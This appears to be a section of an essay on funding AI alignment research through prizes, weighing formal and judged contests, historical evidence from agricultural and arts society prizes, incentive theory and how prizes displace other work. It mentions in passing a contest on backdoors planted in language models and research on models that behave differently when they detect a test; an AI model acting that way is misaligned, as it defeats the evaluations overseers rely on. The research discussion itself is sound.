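### Which problems get formal prizes

A formal prize by definition needs an exact problem statement, but sponsors can spend money in other ways. ARC put a fifth of its prize money into a judged prize for ideas, and a grant can pay for work that no rule can score. The need for exactness does damage only if sponsors neglect these other methods or formal prizes attract so much attention that researchers neglect everything else.

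The claim about agent foundations is easier to check. Six recent contests had an exact or nearly exact winning condition, not counting one on detecting training data, which is only loosely about alignment.

| Subject | Contests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised agents | Wentworth and Lorell's two bounties on natural latents | 2 |
| Untrained networks | ARC's white-box estimation challenge | 1 |
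| Trained language models | The 2024 contest on planted backdoors, Jane Street's puzzle, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge | 3 |

Only two of the six prizes on the list concern agent foundations, and together they offered $1,000, compared with about $120,000 for the best scores in ARC's contest. The list is too short to establish a rate, and it probably misses small bounties that researchers have posted on forums. But researchers have won far more for agent foundations work in judged contests than in contests with exact rules. Kosoy, Demski and Garrabrant, Thornley, and Snyder won about $42,000 in total from judged contests for work on idealised agents.

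The critics have a point even outside agent foundations. Exact scoring seems to favour simplified problems in every branch of alignment, including the empirical ones. Partly to make scoring possible, ARC used random networks, and Rando and colleagues planted their own backdoors in a contest about trained models. Both choices moved the contests away from the real problem.

Rethink Priorities had the opposite worry, that prizes might take some research hours away from theory. The author expected prizes to suit empirical alignment research better, because successful inducement prizes have usually been for engineering problems, where everyone can see whether the device works. He advised against an enormous prize for philosophy or theory.

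He wrote this in 2022, when judging a long proof still took experts months. Lean has since made prizes for theorems easier to judge, at least where someone has already written the definitions. The kind of research that prizes encourage therefore depends on what is easy to judge at the time, and it may change again.

### Whether prizes add researchers or move them

A prize enlarges the alignment field only if it attracts people from outside it. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the Rethink Priorities author, told him that otherwise "we're just redirecting alignment work towards certain problems". She also doubted that money would attract the best outsiders, since people with established careers in computer science are already well paid and would have a lot to lose by switching.

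The largest study of prizes and research topics covers only recognition awards. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way for the ten years before the award. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers, 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists than the matched topics.

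Jin and colleagues present this as a correlation, because committees may choose topics that were about to grow anyway. They also found that among 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funding stayed about level after the award, so an increase in NIH funding doesn't explain the growth.

Even if the awards caused the growth in their topics, they may not have enlarged science as a whole. If a field has twelve topics that each attract 100 new researchers a year, and a prize for one topic draws three people away from each of the other eleven, the prize topic gets 133 and the others get 97. That is a 37% gap, although the field hasn't gained anyone. About 46% of the new entrants in the study were at the start of their careers, but most of them would presumably have written their first paper on another topic without the prize.

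An award for finished work also shows young researchers that a topic has produced something important, whereas an inducement prize shows them that a problem is still open, and stops paying once somebody solves it.

Better evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered money and medals for farm machinery at its annual shows and announced the categories a year ahead. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. Doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entries, and each extra medal with 12% more.

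If the society had offered prizes where inventors were already busy, it would have seen many entries even if the prizes had no effect. Brunt and colleagues therefore looked separately at 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle. In those years, each extra medal was associated with 18% more renewed patents, meaning patents that their owners valued enough to pay a £50 fee to keep in force. The estimate was sensitive to whether the analysis controlled for prize money, and the prizes had no significant effect on patents in the longer periods.

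Brunt and colleagues tested whether the prizes only moved inventors between categories by following people who entered more than once during the rotation. Of 454 repeat entrants, 95 changed category, but prizes did not significantly raise the odds of a change. They concluded that redirection could not explain the increase in patents. A later abstract, for *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), is more cautious and attributes part of the increase to redirection.

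The test could have missed a modest shift. It also covers only moves between kinds of farm machinery, so someone who gave up designing railway engines to build a reaper would look like a newcomer. Brunt and colleagues also acknowledge that inventors may have taken out more patents just to protect machines they were about to exhibit.

Patents in the prize categories rose even among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because everyone learned from the announcements where the society wanted improvement. A badly chosen prize problem could therefore waste the time of researchers who never enter, as well as that of the entrants.

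The Royal Society of Arts had much less influence on inventors. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, reports that between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered premiums worth £150,329, counting some repeated offers more than once, and paid out £28,214. It refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable usually patented it and ignored the prize. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, gave up a twenty-guinea award for his window shutters because he preferred a patent. In a sample of about 2,500 awards, medals tended to go to technologies that had fewer patents in the following decades.

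Alignment researchers rarely patent their results, but the best of them can get well-paid jobs. If these top researchers ignore prizes as Morris did, a prize will attract mainly people with less valuable alternatives. That would limit the harm the critics fear, because the entrants would be giving up less, but it would also limit what the sponsor could gain.

Changing what established scientists study seems to be expensive. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) used applications to NIH grant competitions on narrow topics, each worth about $2–3 million, to estimate that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change the content of their research by 30%. The changes among winners faded after four to five years. A 10% chance of a $1 million prize has an expected value of $100,000, one fortieth of that $4 million.

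These were grants, and their applicants ran biomedical laboratories with specialised staff and equipment. A mathematician can spend a weekend on an alignment problem without changing careers, so a prize can attract brief attempts much more cheaply than the NIH could redirect a laboratory.

Alignment's own contests provide only anecdotal evidence about whether prizes divert effort from other research. Turner spent perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week on his winning entry while he was a student, so it took little time from alignment research. Harwood and Gillen might otherwise have spent their 20 hours on the natural-latents proof doing similar mathematics. One entrant in ARC's contest edited no code by hand, so computers now do some of the work that prizes attract.

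### Rewarding the part that can be measured

A prize can also change how researchers work on a topic they would have chosen anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the mechanism using the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on the skills tested and less on curiosity or clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

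As an example with invented numbers, suppose two alignment researchers divide their time between proving theorems, which a sponsor can count, and checking whether the definitions fit real systems, which it can't. On a fixed salary, each works 10 hours a week and divides the time as the sponsor asks. A researcher with a bonus for theorems works 14 hours, all on proving. The value of their work is the hours of proving multiplied by the hours of checking, so it is zero if either is missing.

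| Pay | Hours proving | Hours checking | Value before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on a salary | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Both with a bonus | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| One with a bonus, one on a salary | 14 | 10 | 140 |

With bonuses for both, the researchers work harder and produce nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this result for a worker whose time is interchangeable between tasks. If the unmeasurable task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the other task is easy to measure. They also found that an employer should give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give another worker the rest, as in the last row.

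When the unmeasured work is valuable but not essential, the best reward depends on how much of it the reward displaces. If the sponsor can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, their formula becomes

reward = v₁ − d × v₂,

where v₁ is the value of an extra hour of measured work, v₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. If v₁ is 10 and v₂ is 20, the best reward is 6 per hour when d is 0.2. When d is 0.6 the formula gives −2, so the sponsor should not reward the measured task at all.

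The loss can also be negative. If checking definitions makes theorems easier to prove, a researcher who wants the reward will check definitions more, and the best reward rises to 14 when d is −0.2. A sponsor can use this by choosing problems that entrants can't solve well without the unmeasured work. ARC could have done this by scoring entries on several network sizes.

Unlike the workers in this model, most prize entrants have no contract with the sponsor. A newcomer has no alignment work to give up, so d is zero. The model applies best to researchers already in the field, who can choose between the two kinds of work.

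### What the displaced work is worth

The same subtraction applies to the field as a whole. Suppose each hour spent on the prize problem is worth 1, a share m of those hours comes from other alignment work, and that work is worth r per hour. Each hour then has a net value of 1 − m × r, so the prize harms the field when m × r is greater than 1. The table gives the net value of 1,000 hours, ignoring the prize money.

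| Share from other alignment work | Other work worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +900 | +800 | +600 |
| 50% | +500 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 90% | +100 | −800 | −2,600 |

The critics can therefore be right even if existing alignment researchers do less than half of the work on prize problems. If an hour of the displaced work is worth four times as much as an hour on the prize problem, the prize does harm when more than a quarter of the hours spent on it are taken from that work. But if the displaced work is worth no more than the prize problem, the prize does no harm on this measure, even when every entrant already works on alignment.

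Nobody can measure r, and it varies by entrant. A mathematician who leaves number theory for three months takes nothing away from alignment research, and someone in agent foundations who turns to a bounty in the same area may take away very little. The damage occurs when a researcher stops studying, say, whether models behave differently when they detect a test, in order to climb a leaderboard.

The critics' best recent evidence is that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cheaply improved scores on well-measured failures. If machines can do scored work that cheaply, an hour of a person's time is worth relatively more on questions that nobody can score yet. But prizes may also draw fewer people away from those questions, because entrants can leave the scored work to machines.

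Formal prizes are still small compared with other funding. Four judged contests between 2017 and 2023 paid out about $450,000, and ARC offered $150,000 in 2026, of which about $120,000 depends on scores. The Alignment Project has over £15 million (roughly $20 million), so ARC's score-based prize money is about 0.6% of that one grant fund. AI companies probably spend much more, but a non-exhaustive search found no current totals for their alignment research. Buckmaster and Alpöge estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, 100 times the prize money in ARC's contest, though this estimate is disputed.

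The amount of prize money is an imperfect guide to influence, as the work on a $500 bounty for natural latents shows. But six contests have probably not changed the direction of alignment research much, for better or worse.

The critics' argument is much stronger against the billion-dollar prize that Karnofsky imagined than against the formal prizes that exist. Rethink Priorities' middle forecast of 175,000 hours is about 88 years of full-time work. If people already in the field did 30% of that, they would lose about 26 researcher-years of other work. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that alignment researchers with little time to spare would have to write the problem and judge the entries.

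### Spreading the money

A sponsor can reduce the pull of any one scoring rule by holding a portfolio, which divides the money among several kinds of work. One person whom Rethink Priorities consulted preferred several prizes of $10 million to one of $100 million, because different contests would appeal to theorists, machine learning researchers, mathematicians and philosophers. A portfolio can also include work without a winning condition. A sponsor with $1 million might divide it like this:

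| Amount | Method | Work it pays for | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Formal prizes of up to $50,000 | Theorems, and tests on trained models | After a year |
| $100,000 | Judged prizes | Definitions, explanations and reports of failed methods | After each round |
| $600,000 | Grants | Questions that nobody can score yet | After two years, with a review halfway |

The amounts are illustrative, but grants should probably get the largest share, since they can fund people before anyone knows what a good result would look like. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate the tasks, with researchers on grants working on the unmeasured questions without worrying about their ranking while others compete for the formal prizes.

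The Royal Agricultural Society's rotation spread a portfolio of prizes over time. It gave inventors longer notice, and the prizes' effects on entries and patents were strongest in those years. But it treated all kinds of machinery about equally, and the society abandoned it after progress in some categories stalled. The society also let judges reward inventions that nobody had anticipated, which is worth copying because AI changes so fast.

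A sponsor that funds both formal prizes and grants can balance the money between them more easily than the attention they receive. A formal prize has a deadline, a winner and often a public ranking, so it may dominate discussion even with a third of the budget. The sponsor can compensate by publicizing grant-funded results as much as prize results.

### Keeping prizes small

Small prizes limit what a sponsor loses on a bad problem, and they may attract nearly as many people as large ones. In Brunt and colleagues' data, doubling the number of money prizes was associated with 23% more entries, while raising their average value was associated with slightly fewer entries. The money covered only about a third of the price of one machine, but a winner could advertise the society's approval to buyers.

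This finding also shows a weakness in the remedy of offering smaller prizes. If people enter mainly for recognition, a small prize from a respected organisation can steer them as strongly as a large one. A sponsor that cuts the reward from $1 million to $50,000 saves money but still has to choose the problem carefully. Small prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid, since most entrants win nothing.

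### Grants for what nobody can score

Rethink Priorities noted that the money might be better spent on very large salaries for alignment researchers than on a prize, because a salary secures nearly full-time work. A prize might buy ten hours of optional attention, which may not lead to more.

Targeted grants may also draw stronger applicants than Khan's prizes did. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) confirms that switching topics is costly for scientists, but finds that the greater productivity of those who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the cost. In the discussion after the AI Alignment Prize ended, one participant suggested a flat subsidy for beginners' study and mentoring, because beginners need gradual rewards rather than one high-stakes contest.

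Grants can also fund formal work. The Alignment Project funds research in computational complexity theory because it thinks high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as experiments.

Grants steer people too, since applicants propose what they think the funder wants. A funder can correct a bad choice more easily with a grant than with a prize, but only if it reviews the work and is willing to change its plans.

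### Ending prizes on time

A prize without an expiry date can stay on offer after the reason for it has gone. In 1782 the Royal Society of Arts offered a gold medal for a cheap, portable transit instrument, a telescope for timing the passage of stars. Astronomers had used such instruments since 1690, and even later it wasn't clear why the society wanted another. Khan reports that the medal stayed on the list, unclaimed, until 1819. In 1795 the society was also offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning.

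An alignment prize can become outdated much faster than that, especially if its formal statement names a particular model. If the prize has an expiry date, the sponsor must decide whether the problem is still worth solving before renewing the offer. The date can also give entrants a point at which to stop, although researchers who have spent a year learning a topic may well stay with it.

The sponsor should publish the terms of any extension at the start, as it should for amendments. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society withheld its gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, but it kept the competition open and awarded the medal the following year. The extension was sensible because inventors were clearly close to succeeding.

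Before renewing a prize, a sponsor could also ask every entrant how many hours they spent on it and what they would otherwise have worked on. The answers will be rough, but if the sponsor asks after the awards are final, nobody can gain prize money by exaggerating. Suppose 40% of the hours came from other alignment work, which the sponsor believes is three times as valuable per hour as work on the prize problem. Each hour spent on the prize then had an average net value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 hours of prize work, and the sponsor should let the prize expire.
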